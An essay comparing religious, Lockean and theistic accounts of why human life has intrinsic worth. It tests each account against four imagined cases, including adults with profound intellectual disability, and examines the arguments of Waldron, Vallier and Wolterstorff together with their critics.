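# Why human life has intrinsic value: religious, secular and social-contract accounts compared

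## What intrinsic value means and what an account of it must explain

Many people hold that every human life has worth in itself, whatever the person contributes to others. This belief appears in religious teaching, moral philosophy and law. The United Nations affirmed the "inherent dignity" of "all members of the human family" in the preamble to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Religious writers commonly hold that human life has intrinsic value because God made or loves each person. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, traced this value to reason, and others have traced it to the human nature that all people share. Social-contract theorists start from the rules that people would agree to live under. Other writers start from the care and community that bind people to one another.

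These accounts give much the same answer for healthy, working adults who can argue for their own interests, but they differ on people who depend heavily on others and can give little back. Whether any of the accounts requires protecting them depends on distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday talk about "the value of life."

### Intrinsic, instrumental and final value

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. A thing can have it without anyone knowing. Langton points out in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers.

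Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. The answer it considers is that it is good that they get what they need, perhaps because this gives them pleasure. If each of these things is good only because of the next, the chain has to end with something that is good in its own right.

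The phrase "in itself" covers two ideas, however. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983) separates them. The first distinction is between ends, which we value for their own sake, and means, which we value for what they lead to. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from somewhere else. "Instrumental" belongs to the first distinction and "intrinsic" to the second, so the two words are not true opposites. A thing can be good for its own sake even if its goodness comes from outside it. Final value is the value of whatever we rightly value for its own sake, wherever that value comes from.

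A thing's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, can differ from its intrinsic value. On the strict reading, which goes back to the British philosopher G. E. Moore, intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties. An original painting and a forgery that matches it down to the last crack in the varnish therefore have equal intrinsic value. Yet many people treasure the original for its own sake and care nothing for the copy, because of who painted the original. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) gives further examples, including a wilderness that no human has touched and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Similarly, the last few animals of a species may matter for their own sakes partly because so few others exist, which is a fact about the rest of the world.

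Some philosophers object that the dress is only a means, because it lets admirers feel connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never go there. A more technical objection is that the value belongs to the state of affairs in which the untouched wilderness exists, rather than to the wilderness itself. Since being untouched is part of that state, the value would be intrinsic after all. They reply that this gets the explanation backwards, because the existence of the wilderness matters because the wilderness does. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman asks why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that this is a fair worry. Their examples support the possibility that final value can depend on a relation, but whether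 human worth is like that needs a separate argument.

The question of where a value comes from is also ambiguous. It may be about the features that make a thing valuable, or about whatever makes those features count. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen draw a comparison with chess. A move is legal because of how the pieces stand on the board, but their position has that effect only because people have adopted the rules of chess. A religious account of human worth could follow the same pattern, with reason as the feature that gives a person worth and God's will as the thing that makes reason count. Or God's love might itself be the feature. Both accounts depend on God, but to lose worth a person would have to lose reason on the first account and God's love on the second.

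### The life and the person who lives it

"Human life has intrinsic value" can be a claim about being alive or about the person. The American philosopher William Frankena put life first in a long list of intrinsic goods that also includes consciousness, health and pleasure. These are conditions that a person can be in, and it makes sense to want more of them. A person's worth is harder to think of as an amount. Kant said that rational beings have a dignity "above all price". If he had meant that they add infinite goodness to the world, then our world would be the best of all possible worlds because it contains them, and he rejected that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value therefore takes his remark to be about how we ought to behave towards rational beings, rather than how much goodness they add.

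Elizabeth Anderson, another American philosopher, describes a case that shows how the two claims differ. Someone who loves a gravely ill man may wish him a quick and merciful death. The wish implies that going on living is no longer good for him, but not that he has stopped mattering, since the wish comes from concern for him. Similarly, someone who suffers a great deal of pain may have a worse life than other people without having any less worth.

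Final value is still not quite what people mean by the worth of a person, because a painting can have final value even though nobody owes it anything. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, therefore adds a further distinction between valuable things that we have reasons to act on behalf of and those that only add value to something larger.

A being has moral status if its treatment matters for its own sake. Full moral status is the highest degree, usually credited to ordinary adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, it consists mainly of a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Some philosophers add a strong reason to give aid and a strong reason to treat the being fairly. These additions matter because a rule that only forbids killing does little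 for a person who cannot feed herself.

Dignity is the worth of a person that calls for respect and does not vary with merit or rank. But Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined the word as "rank of elevation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word was not consistently used to mean an unearned worth that everyone shares until about 1830 to 1850.

A ground is the fact that explains why a being has worth or moral status. Proposed grounds include reason, membership of the human species, and inclusion by other people, on the view that human community gives a being its worth. Most people credit full moral status to infants and to people with severe cognitive impairments, but deny it to most animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey of proposed grounds concludes that none fully fits this pattern.

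### Who counts as a non-contributing person

A non-contributing person is someone who permanently takes more from a cooperative system of work, exchange and public services than he or she can give to it. The term leaves out much of what people give each other, and parents of a disabled child may rightly say that the child has given them more than anyone else has. It describes one kind of balance and is not a judgement on the person.

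Selfish people's reasons to help someone who takes more than she gives depend partly on how long this lasts. If a builder breaks her leg and cannot work for some months, even selfish neighbours have a reason to support her, since she will be back at work and any of them might break a leg. If she is permanently incapacitated, they lose at least the hope of being repaid. Whether someone takes more than he gives also depends on the period counted. A retired man who needs nursing will never again give as much as he takes, but he may have given more over his whole life.

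Some incapacity is largely due to a person's surroundings. A man who uses a wheelchair may be unable to work in a building with stairs but able to work in one with a lift. Intellectual disability is also partly social. *Definitions, Classification, and Epidemiology of Intellectual Disability* describes it as a social construct whose core features include impaired everyday functioning as well as impaired intelligence, and how well someone functions depends partly on what everyday life demands. People whose surroundings keep them from contributing do not belong in the category of people who cannot contribute, because others could change those surroundings. But no such change would enable someone who has almost no language and needs help to eat to repay the cost of her care.

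A society may be unable to reverse an incapacity that it could have prevented. Iodine deficiency can damage a child's brain for life. *The global burden, trends, and inequalities*, a study of the resulting disabilities, found that profound intellectual disability accounted for most of the burden. Iodised salt would have prevented the damage but cannot reverse it. The person may have a claim on the society that failed her, in addition to any claim she has simply as a person.

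People with profound intellectual disability, the most severe form of intellectual disability, understand little or no language and need care all their lives. Statisticians often define it by an IQ below 20, the cut-off in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. According to *Types and Diagnosis of Childhood Intellectual Disabilities*, current diagnostic manuals give more weight to everyday functioning than to IQ alone. The condition is the clearest example of an incapacity that is permanent and that society cannot remove. John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of the social contract, set it aside by assuming that citizens cooperate fully.

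Estimates of how many people have an intellectual disability are rough. Using data from the Global Burden of Disease study, Nair, Chen and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Significant regional inequalities in the prevalence of intellectual disability* that 107.6 million people, or 1.39% of the world's population, had one in 2019. The Global Burden of Disease figures for 2013 put about 6.3 million people in the profound band, a little under one person in a thousand, and another 14 million in the severe band. For England, Yu, Sheehan and colleagues (2026), in *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death*, report that about 1.3 million people have an intellectual disability and that about 5% of them have a severe or profound one, which comes to some 65,000 people.

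The English share is well below the worldwide one, which was about 13% in 2013. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap, and poverty may explain some of it too. Nair and colleagues found a rate of intellectual disability of 2.42% in lower-middle-development regions and 0.33% in the most developed ones, and they list malnutrition and poor care in pregnancy and childbirth among the likely causes.

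A diagnosis does not settle what a person can or cannot do, and tests can miss abilities that a person does not express in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* defines "radical cognitive disability" as the lack of such capacities as self-consciousness or the ability to act on reasons, without assuming that any actual person has it. The philosopher Eva Kittay argues that there is no ground for assuming that anyone does. Jeff McMahan, who doubts that all human beings have equal moral status, replies that some people very probably do, because brain development is continuous and can stop before these capacities appear. Philosophers' claims about what "the profoundly disabled" lack are therefore assumptions about imagined cases, and applying them to a particular person is risky.

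### Four cases

We can compare the accounts by applying each to the same four imagined people. All four are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, because people disagree about the moral status of human beings who cannot be conscious at all.

- An infant, a few weeks old and healthy, gives nothing now but will probably contribute for decades.
- A retired worker, clear in mind, contributed for forty years and will need daily nursing until he dies.
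- An adult with profound intellectual disability has a devoted family. She does not speak, needs help to eat and wash, and responds to familiar voices.
- An adult with the same disability and the same needs has no one. His parents are dead, no friend or relative visits, and paid staff look after him.

Only the two disabled adults are non-contributing in the full sense, because the infant's incapacity is temporary and the retired worker contributed throughout his working life. The two adults differ only in whether anyone loves them, so if an account protects the woman better than the man, that must be the reason.

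### What to ask of each account

An account of intrinsic value must explain whose lives have it. If that value depends on the ability to reason, the retired worker qualifies, the two disabled adults may not, and the infant has at most the prospect of that ability. If it depends on the ability to feel pain, all four qualify, and so do a great many animals. Most philosophers who speak of full moral status also hold that everyone above a certain threshold has the same status, however far above it they are. They then have to explain why a small difference in ability near the threshold should make so large a difference to a person's protection.

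An account of intrinsic value must also explain whether mistreating a person wrongs that person or only someone else. Langton imagines a woman who values a yapping chihuahua only for the sake of the friend who owns it. Neighbours could likewise treat the disabled woman well only for the sake of her family. This would protect her, but cruelty to her would then wrong her parents and not her, and nobody would have such a reason to be good to the man who has no one. Other indirect reasons are more general. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested that if we treat infants without tenderness, they may grow into people who mistreat us. Another argument is that a rule in favour of cognitively impaired people would protect any of us who became impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status allows that such reasons may be good ones, but they concern the interests of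 other people and so cannot show that the infant or the impaired person has moral status.

How secure a person's worth is depends on whether its ground can be lost, and calling that worth "intrinsic" does not settle that. Langton contrasts an umpire who calls "Out!" with a boss who says the same word to an employee. The umpire is trying to report something that is already true, while the boss dismisses the employee by saying it. If human worth is conferred in the way the boss dismisses the employee, whoever confers it may be able to withhold it. But worth that comes from an outside source need not be fragile. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that if our preferences give things value, the preferences we actually have might give a thing value even in circumstances where we would have felt differently about it. An internal ground can also be lost. A person's ability to reason is internal,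 for example, but dementia can destroy it.

People also mean at least three different things when they call it "necessary" for a society to protect those who contribute nothing. They may mean that protection is morally required. They may mean that the claim to protection holds in all circumstances, including during a famine or when public opinion turns against the people concerned, though no theory can guarantee that anyone will honour it. Or they may mean that a society needs to protect its weakest members for its own good, because abandoning them would make it more frightened, more brutal or less stable.

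A claim can be necessary in one of these senses but not the others. A duty of care that rests on affection may be a moral requirement while the affection lasts and disappear with it. If a government funds care homes only because neglect would spread fear among voters, its reason is society's own good, and it would lose that reason if voters stopped noticing. The man who has no one is most exposed to both dangers, because no family loves him and his neighbours could neglect him for years without harm to themselves.

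## Worth that comes from being made by God

A man with profound intellectual disability whom nobody visits needs a worth that does not depend on anyone noticing him, and accounts that start from creation offer one. If God gave people their worth by making them, no relative, voter or government can take it away. But the accounts differ over what God gave, and some give better protection than others to people who never reason much.

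### The image of God

Jews and Christians usually begin with the creation story in Genesis 1. On the sixth day, after making the animals, God creates human beings, male and female, "in his own image" (Genesis 1:27). The chapter doesn't define the phrase. The phrase takes on a moral use after the Flood, when God tells Noah that anyone who sheds human blood shall have his own shed by human beings, because God made mankind in his image (Genesis 9:6). Interpreters usually take the clause about the image to mean that murder is so grave because of what the victim is, rather than what the survivors lose. Others take it to explain why human beings, as God's representatives, have the authority to punish a murderer.

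Israel's neighbours used the phrase "image of God" only for kings. Mumford, in *The Foundations of Human Dignity*, quotes an address in which the Egyptian god Amon-Re calls Pharaoh Amenophis III "my very own image". Mumford argues that Genesis extends this royal title to everyone.

Interpreters have explained the image mainly as a set of capacities, a relationship with God, or an office. On the capacity reading, people resemble God because they have reason and free will. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) notes in *Human Rights in Judaeo-Christian Thought* that Jewish and Christian thinkers have linked the image with the ability to grasp something of God and his purposes. The capacity reading explains why people bear the image and cattle do not. But if each individual must have the capacities, a woman who has never reasoned does not bear the image. Secular accounts based on capacities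 have the same problem. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian whom Mumford quotes, assigned the image to the whole of humankind at once, so the woman bears it because she is human. Defenders of this view must still explain why the powers that most members of a kind have should give worth to a member who lacks them.

On the relational reading, to bear God's image is to stand in a relationship with God. The theologian Hans Reinders makes friendship the mark of being human, according to Reading Religion's review of *In God's Image*. A person can receive friendship without doing anything, so this reading covers both disabled adults, although the man has only God's friendship to rely on. Peter Comensoli, the Catholic bishop who wrote *In God's Image*, rejects the approach. He objects that it turns disabled people into non-persons on whom God or other people kindly bestow personhood, according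 to Catholic World Report's *Are those with profound cognitive impairments still human persons?* He holds that personhood is inherent in every human being and that others only recognise it. Reinders's supporters could answer that God's friendship is a gift to a professor as much as to the disabled man, so both become persons in the same way.

The office reading starts from the verse before, in which God gives human beings dominion over the other creatures. One theologian whom Waldron quotes calls man God's "vice-regent", and American evangelicals have taken the idea as a call to take part in politics. The two disabled adults cannot govern anything, but someone can hold an office without exercising it. A baby can inherit a throne, and his subjects owe him a king's respect while a regent rules. However, the two adults will never be able to govern, whereas the baby will probably rule one day.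 The office reading therefore covers the two adults only if humankind as a whole holds the office and every member shares its rank.

Waldron values the doctrine because he thinks the sacred can't be weighed like other goods. If dignity is one good among others, it seems right to torture one suspect to save thousands of people from a bomb, since their dignity counts too. He cites a 2006 judgment on the killing of suspected terrorists in which Aharon Barak, of Israel's Supreme Court, wrote that God created unlawful combatants "as well in his image". The same reasoning would stop a society from killing the man who has no one so that it can spend the money for his care on several other people. The doctrine does not settle how much the society should spend on him.

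In *The Image of God* (2010), Waldron also warns that the doctrine may not be able to support human rights in the way theorists want. Martin Luther taught that since the Fall people have been more like the devil than like God, and John Calvin thought that only a "relic" of the image remained. Many religious teachers treat respect for the image mainly as the bearer's own duty to live a life worthy of it, whereas a right has to create duties for other people. Believers don't always act on the doctrine either. A 2005 poll that Waldron cites found strong support for torture among American Christians and more opposition among secular Americans.

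A Talmudic parable raises a further difficulty. One twin brother becomes a king and the other a bandit. The king has the bandit hanged, but everyone who sees the body cries out that the king is hanged, so he orders his men to take it down. Waldron reads the story as a warning that whoever degrades a human body presents God in an ugly light. Yet the king acts to protect his own honour, and the bandit benefits only because he looks like the king.

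### Locke and God's property

The English philosopher John Locke puts the point in terms of ownership. In section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that no one ought to harm another person in "life, health, liberty, or possessions", because all people are the work of one all-powerful and wise maker. They are therefore God's property, made to last as long as he pleases, not as long as other people please. On this view, someone who kills another person destroys what belongs to God, and Locke denies that people are free to kill themselves for the same reason.

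According to this argument, God made the disabled man as much as he made the builder or the retired worker, so the man's worth does not depend on what he contributes, and only God may decide when his life ends.

The American philosopher Eric Mack, in *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*, calls the argument "strangely misdirected". If a killer trespasses on God's property, the killer wrongs God, and nothing follows about the victim's rights. Someone who smashes a borrowed vase wrongs its owner, not the vase. The argument would also rule out using cattle, since God made them too, but Locke thinks people may use them.

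Some scholars accept that duties come first in Locke. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* describes it, people have rights so that they can fulfil their duties, including their duties to God. A killer would then wrong the victim too, by stopping her from doing what God sent her to do. This explains less well how killing wrongs a person who cannot carry out any duty. Jan Muis (2014) argues in *Human rights and divine justice* that God gave rights to all human beings through acts of justice, one of which was creation. If God has given people a right to their lives, killing them violates something that is theirs. Muis's account protects everyone, but it rests on God's gift of rights, not on God's ownership of people.

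Section 6 also contains an argument that concerns the victim. Locke writes that people have similar faculties and share "one community of nature", so nobody may treat others as if they existed for his use. Doing so would wrong the person used. The philosopher A. John Simmons finds hints of Kant in such passages and thinks that much of Locke's theory can stand without its religious premises. But this argument appeals to similar faculties, which the disabled man may not have. Locke's other argument covers everyone, but it makes killing a wrong to God rather than to the victim.

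Locke also requires everyone to preserve the rest of mankind as far as he can, provided that "his own preservation comes not in competition". Most scholars think he also recognises a duty of charity towards people who have no other way to live. In ordinary times a Lockean society must therefore feed the disabled man. In a famine, a neighbour with only enough food for himself need not share it, though he still may not kill the man to save food.

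Waldron's *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002) tries to explain why Locke thought people were equal. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued that the boundaries between species come from the ideas by which people sort things, not from sharp lines in nature. Waldron concludes that Locke could not have based equality on membership of the human species. He proposes that Locke based it on the power to abstract, which is the ability to form general ideas from particular experiences. A statesman reasons far better than a day-labourer, but both have this power, and differences above that threshold do not affect their basic standing. The power matters because a being who has it can know that God exists and, in Waldron's words, "answer responsibly to His commandments" (quoted in First Things' *Servants of One Sovereign Master*). Waldron argues that without God there would be no reason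 to give this one ability so much weight.

Critics dispute both Waldron's reading of Locke and his conclusion that equality needs a religious basis. Nuovo, reviewing *God, Locke and Equality*, thinks Waldron constructed the argument himself, and that Locke did not need it because he believed on the authority of Scripture that all Adam's descendants are one kind. Stolzenberg and Yaffe (2006), in *Waldron's Locke and Locke's Waldron*, reply that Locke treated moral categories, such as "agents capable of a law", differently from natural species, so Waldron has not established his conclusion.

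Even if Waldron is right about Locke, the account leaves out some human beings. Stolzenberg and Yaffe note that some lack the power to abstract, and that some animals may have it. Waldron later took up the problem in a lecture, *Hard and heart-breaking cases*, and a book, *One Another's Equals*. According to Shand's review of the book, Waldron suggests that a profoundly disabled human being, unlike a chimpanzee, has a human potential that has been tragically compromised. Waldron admits that it is an open question whether this difference matters morally.

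### *Dignitas Infinita*

Pope Francis approved *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. It distinguishes four senses of dignity. Ontological dignity belongs to a person simply because he or she exists and "is willed, created, and loved by God". Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions, and existential dignity concerns whether people experience their own lives as dignified. A retired worker may come to feel that his life is undignified, but on this view his ontological dignity stays the same.

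The Dicastery rejects the capacity reading of Genesis, holding that the "image" does not refer to the soul's intellectual abilities and that the body shares in it. It keeps the classical definition of a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature", but takes "nature" to mean the kind of being someone is. People who cannot use the powers of that nature still have it, and their dignity is complete because the only requirement is membership of the human species. The Dicastery opposes those who would deny personal dignity to unborn children, dependent old people and people with mental disabilities.

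The Dicastery argues that if dignity depended on a judgement about someone's ability to understand and act freely, it would be subject to "varying and arbitrary judgments". This is a good reason to want a more secure basis for dignity, but it does not show that one exists. For that basis, the Dicastery relies on Christian teaching about creation, the Incarnation and eternal life, although it also holds that reason alone can recognise human dignity.

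The Dicastery describes dignity both as "intrinsic" and as "bestowed upon us by God". These descriptions are compatible if God gives dignity in the act of giving existence. A carpenter who makes a round table does not add the roundness afterwards, and the roundness belongs to the table even though the carpenter caused it. But if God's love is part of what gives a person worth, that worth is relational and not intrinsic in the strict sense that goes back to Moore. Neither the Dicastery nor the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's permission, chooses between these readings. The Commission's text describes infinite dignity as "a free gift that precedes us".

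The practical demands are clearer. The Dicastery quotes Pope Francis's statement that people have a right to live with dignity and to develop "even if they are unproductive" or have limitations from birth, which makes this a right to support as well as safety. The Dicastery also condemns the death penalty, because even the worst criminal keeps his dignity. Yet Genesis 9:6, on its plainest reading, requires that killers be put to death because humans are made in God's image.

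### Jewish and Islamic texts

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, describes how judges should warn witnesses in a capital case (Sanhedrin 4:5). The judges explain that God created Adam alone to teach that whoever destroys one life destroys, as it were, a whole world, and that whoever saves one saves a whole world. Some manuscripts limit the saying to Jewish lives and others do not. Part of the reasoning concerns descendants, since a false witness is responsible for the blood of the victim and of all the children the victim might have had. The passage also makes a comparison that applies equally to people who will never have children. A human ruler stamps many coins with one die and they all look alike, whereas God stamps everyone with the die of the first man and no two people are the same.

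The Qur'an contains a close parallel to the saying about one life (5:32), with exceptions for killing in response to murder or the spreading of corruption in the land. It also states that God has honoured the children of Adam, carried them over land and sea and favoured them above much of his creation (17:70). This verse attaches no condition of faith, merit or ability. Classical commentators' explanations of the honour included reason, speech and upright posture. Those who chose reason faced the same difficulty as the capacity reading of Genesis.

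### Vallier's account of holiness

The philosopher Kevin Vallier (2023), in *Human rights and divine holiness*, tries to give both God and human nature a direct part in explaining people's rights. He sets three conditions for a successful religious theory:

- God must directly explain human rights.
- Human nature must also directly explain them.
- The two together must explain why morality forbids violating rights, even to bring about a greater good.

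Natural-law theories, which Vallier traces to Thomas Aquinas, fail the first condition. They derive rights from what human beings need to flourish, so God matters only because he created beings with those needs. Divine-command theories fail the second condition. They derive rights from God's orders, and human nature matters only as something God takes into account when giving those orders. Vallier finds a similar fault in the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff's view that God's love confers worth on each person.

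A natural-law theorist may not accept the first condition. An architect helps explain why a house keeps out the rain because she designed its roof, and this indirect contribution is as real as a direct one. Vallier demands more because he believes that a God who rules all creation should directly explain everything, including morality.

Vallier's own theory uses the philosopher Mark Murphy's account of holiness, in which a holy being is one that people fittingly want to be close to and fittingly feel unworthy to approach. Only God is holy in his own right, but other things can be holy in a derivative way, as the Ark of the Covenant was because God was present in it. Vallier argues that all people are holy because they resemble God. In Christian teaching God is love, and God made human beings with the capacity to love, which Vallier defines as the capacity to desire another's good and union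 with the other, and to act on those desires. By giving people this capacity, God made human nature holy, and every human being is holy as an instance of it. Vallier rejects three other relations to God as the basis for this holiness. Being God's creation is not enough, since God made everything. The Incarnation might not have happened, and people can refuse to let God dwell in them, so neither could give everyone rights that hold in all circumstances.

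Holy beings other than God call for reverence, not worship, and rights express that reverence. Vallier thinks holiness also explains why nobody may violate one person to help others, since believers would not profane a holy object even for a great benefit.

Love in Vallier's sense requires reason, free choice and consciousness together, so the capacity to love is no more inclusive than the capacity to reason. The disabled woman responds to familiar voices, and her family may well say that she loves them, but a looser sense of love that plainly included her would also include dogs. Vallier includes her by assuming that each person has an immaterial soul with powers that the body may be unable to express. He holds that disabilities are "physical, not spiritual" and that even brain damage leaves the capacity to love intact. On that assumption, both disabled adults have this capacity in full.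 Readers who do not believe in such a soul have no reason to think so, and no observation of the two adults could settle the matter.

The theory also supports a duty to care for people less strongly than a duty not to kill them. Vallier admits that people can usually respect a holy thing by leaving it alone, so he derives from holiness only a duty of easy rescue. For example, someone who finds the Ark in a collapsing cave must alert people who can save it. This duty doesn't extend to feeding and washing a man every day for fifty years. Vallier leaves most rights to aid to a social contract among free and equal people, so the man's care depends on what those people would agree to.

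Vallier's theory implies that nobody would have rights if God did not exist, yet torture seems wrong whether or not God exists. He accepts the implication because he thinks that without God nothing would exist, including morality. That reply will not persuade someone who thinks that the world might exist without God, and that starving the disabled man would still be wrong in such a world. His theory does allow atheists to recognise a reason to respect others, because they can perceive people's worth just as they perceive the physical world, without knowing that God made it.

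Some religious traditions protect life without tracing its worth to a creator. Jains believe that the universe had no beginning and no maker, yet their first vow is non-violence, and some Jain monks and nuns sweep the ground before them to avoid crushing insects. The first Buddhist precept forbids killing living beings. The *Dhammapada*, an early collection of sayings attributed to the Buddha, explains that all beings, like the listener, fear death and hold life dear. Vallier could count Jains and Buddhists among those who perceive a worth without knowing its source. The explanation in the *Dhammapada* covers the two disabled adults whether or not they can reason, but it also applies to animals, so it does not show why humans should have a higher standing than other creatures that fear death.

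## Worth that comes from God's love

To include people who never reason, Vallier had to assume that every human being has a soul with the power to love. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff instead holds that human beings have worth because God loves them. A person needs no abilities to be loved, so a man who has never spoken can receive God's love as fully as a professor can.

### From rights to worth

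Wolterstorff reaches this view by asking why people have rights. In a lecture, *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?* (2008), he points out that we don't have a right to every good thing we might enjoy, such as a night in the Lincoln bedroom at the White House. A student who writes a first-rate paper, however, has a right to a good grade. A teacher who marks the paper down out of dislike treats the student with what Wolterstorff calls "under-respect", because the low mark would suit only someone who had written a worse paper. He concludes that rights are "what respect for worth requires".

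A human right, as Wolterstorff defines it, depends only on the worth that someone has as a human being. A runner has to win the New York City Marathon to have a right to the prize, but nobody has to achieve anything to have a right not to be tortured. Wolterstorff (2009), in a later lecture also called *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, notes that the United Nations declarations affirm this worth without explaining it. The drafters discussed the basis of human dignity, disagreed, and decided to leave it out.

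His own explanation runs as follows:

- Something about human beings must give them this worth, because worth does not settle on things for no reason.
- Every human being must have that feature, no other animal may have it, and it must give even the most impaired person more worth than any animal has.
- Abilities fail this test, because some human beings lack any ability that one might choose.
- A person can stand in a relationship to God without having any abilities.
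- If God loves someone permanently, and equally with everyone else, that love gives the person great worth.
- If God loves every human being in this way, every human being has the worth that human rights require.

Wolterstorff thinks the image of God does not meet the test by itself. If the image consists of certain capacities, some people lack it, and he doubts that human nature gives much worth to a person who cannot use its powers. He therefore appeals to God's love as well.

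Wolterstorff aims to show that people who already believe God loves everyone can explain why everyone has rights, but he does not try to prove that belief. The literary scholar Justin Neuman quotes him calling the argument "hypothetical" in *Not a foundation but a raft*, a review of Wolterstorff's book *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* in The Immanent Frame. Wolterstorff still has to explain how love can give someone worth, when people often love things for the worth they already have.

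### Love as attachment

*Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights* (Redmond, 2017) sets out the several kinds of love that Wolterstorff distinguishes. One is love as attraction, which responds to something good in the person or thing loved. An admirer loves a painting for beauty it had before the admirer saw it, so this love recognises worth but does not create it.

Love as benevolence aims at another's good. It can improve a person's life only through what the lover does. If someone feeds a hungry man out of kindness, the food makes his life better, but the love itself adds nothing, because the food would have helped him just as much if the giver had acted from vanity.

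Love as attachment does not depend on the merits of what someone loves. Wolterstorff's example is a boy named Nathan who has bonded with a stuffed animal and loves it, even though he knows that it is ugly and that others are nicer. In his 2008 book, Wolterstorff argued that if God loves each human being in this way, that love bestows great worth on each of them.

The example seems to suit people whom others overlook, since Nathan's toy does not have to be attractive or useful. But a visitor who throws the toy on the fire wrongs Nathan, and it would be strange to say that he wrongs the toy. According to Redmond, Wolterstorff has since conceded that God's attachment explains why harming a human being may wrong God, but not why it wrongs the human being. Locke's argument that human beings are God's property has the same gap.

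In the 2008 lecture, Wolterstorff had treated the wrong to God as a strength. He quoted John Calvin's comment on Genesis 9:6 that "no one can be injurious to his brother without wounding God himself". If God is worth far more than any human being, a believer who takes this seriously has a very strong reason not to harm anyone. This reason protects even the man nobody visits, because God notices what happens to him. But the reason concerns the wrong to God, just as the reason not to damage the toy concerns Nathan's feelings.

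Several critics wrote about the attachment account soon after Wolterstorff's book appeared. In *God's Velveteen Rabbit*, Weithman (2009) examined the reasoning from wrongs to worth, which he called the "Argument from Under-Respect" and considered central to Wolterstorff's thought about human rights. His title refers to a children's story in which a toy rabbit becomes real because a child loves it. *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, a sympathetic review in First Things, repeats the comparison approvingly because the story expresses the idea that love can make something precious.

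The story works better than the case of Nathan's toy, because people can wrong a real rabbit. But once the rabbit is alive, the reason not to hurt it is that it is alive, not that the child's love made it so. If God's love works the same way, it explains how human beings came to have some valuable feature, but that feature is what gives them worth.

In *Human value revisited* (2015), the theologian Randal Rauser makes the more modest claim that the history of attachment between God and the human species is part of what makes the species valuable, though not all of it. On this view, God's love does not have to create worth from nothing, but some other account must explain the rest.

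Neuman raises a different problem. Nathan loves one toy and not the others, so the example shows how love can be undeserved but not how it could be equal and universal. As a possible answer, Neuman suggests that the difference between a brilliant thinker and a person with severe Alzheimer's disease may be insignificant to God, just as the difference in speed between a champion cyclist and a child on a tricycle would be insignificant to someone travelling at the speed of light. But by that reasoning, the difference between a human being and a chimpanzee would be very small to God too.

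### The monarch's friends

Wolterstorff now relies on another kind of love, the desire for friendship. He imagines a good and beloved monarch who is lonely and decides to befriend a few of his subjects. Those he chooses feel honoured and list the friendship on their CVs. Wolterstorff argues that "to be honored is to have worth bestowed on one", though he admits that this is "somewhat mysterious".

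His evidence is that the chosen subjects can now be wronged in a new way. If someone the monarch did not choose says sarcastically, "Big deal!", the chosen friend has a right to be angry. The remark insults the friend, and perhaps the monarch too. Wolterstorff infers that the friend's worth has changed, because people cannot gain new grounds for respect unless their worth changes. If God wants to be friends with every human being, then he honours every human being, and whoever mistreats one of them wrongs that person as well as God.

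This version also explains why human beings have this worth and other animals do not. In the blog post *Does God Ground Human Rights?*, Wollen reports Wolterstorff's view that a rational God would not want friendship with creatures whose nature makes it impossible, such as lizards and crocodiles. On this view, human beings can be friends with God because their nature is to be persons, and God can give those who now lack the ability to be friends with him that ability, at least after death.

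In Wolterstorff's analogy, the monarch's friends are proud partly because he did not choose everyone. If he had invited the whole kingdom to be his friends, few people would be proud of the invitation. Wolterstorff needs God's love to honour everyone, so he has to say either that it honours human beings in comparison with other creatures or that an honour can be great without being exclusive. The second claim is plausible in some cases. For example, a child is no less fortunate to have her parents' love if they love her brothers as much.

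Redmond does not think the example shows that honour bestows worth. He imagines that one of the subjects, James, and an acquaintance both mistakenly believe that the monarch wants James as a friend. If the acquaintance sneers "Big deal!", he seems to wrong James exactly as he would if the belief were true, so the monarch's desire does not appear to have given James a new way of being wronged. A defender of Wolterstorff could say that the acquaintance in the mistaken case only tries to belittle an honour, since there is no honour to belittle. Redmond allows that this depends partly on how one counts ways of being wronged.

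His other reply grants that James can suffer a new wrong. Suppose James has won a new car and is excited about it. An acquaintance who responds "Big deal!" wrongs him too, but nobody thinks the car has made James a worthier person. The acquaintance disrespects someone who already has worth by showing contempt for a good thing in his life. Redmond thinks the same explanation fits the monarch's friendship. He adds that Wolterstorff himself distinguishes between what is good in a person's life and what adds to the person's worth, a distinction that Anderson's dying man also illustrated.

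The car case is the more damaging of the two because it offers a simpler explanation of Wolterstorff's evidence, though it does not prove that God's friendship fails to bestow worth. James and the other subjects had full human worth before the monarch noticed them, so the monarch example could show at most that honour adds to existing worth. Wolterstorff needs honour to supply all the worth that protects a severely impaired person, and he gives no case in which it does.

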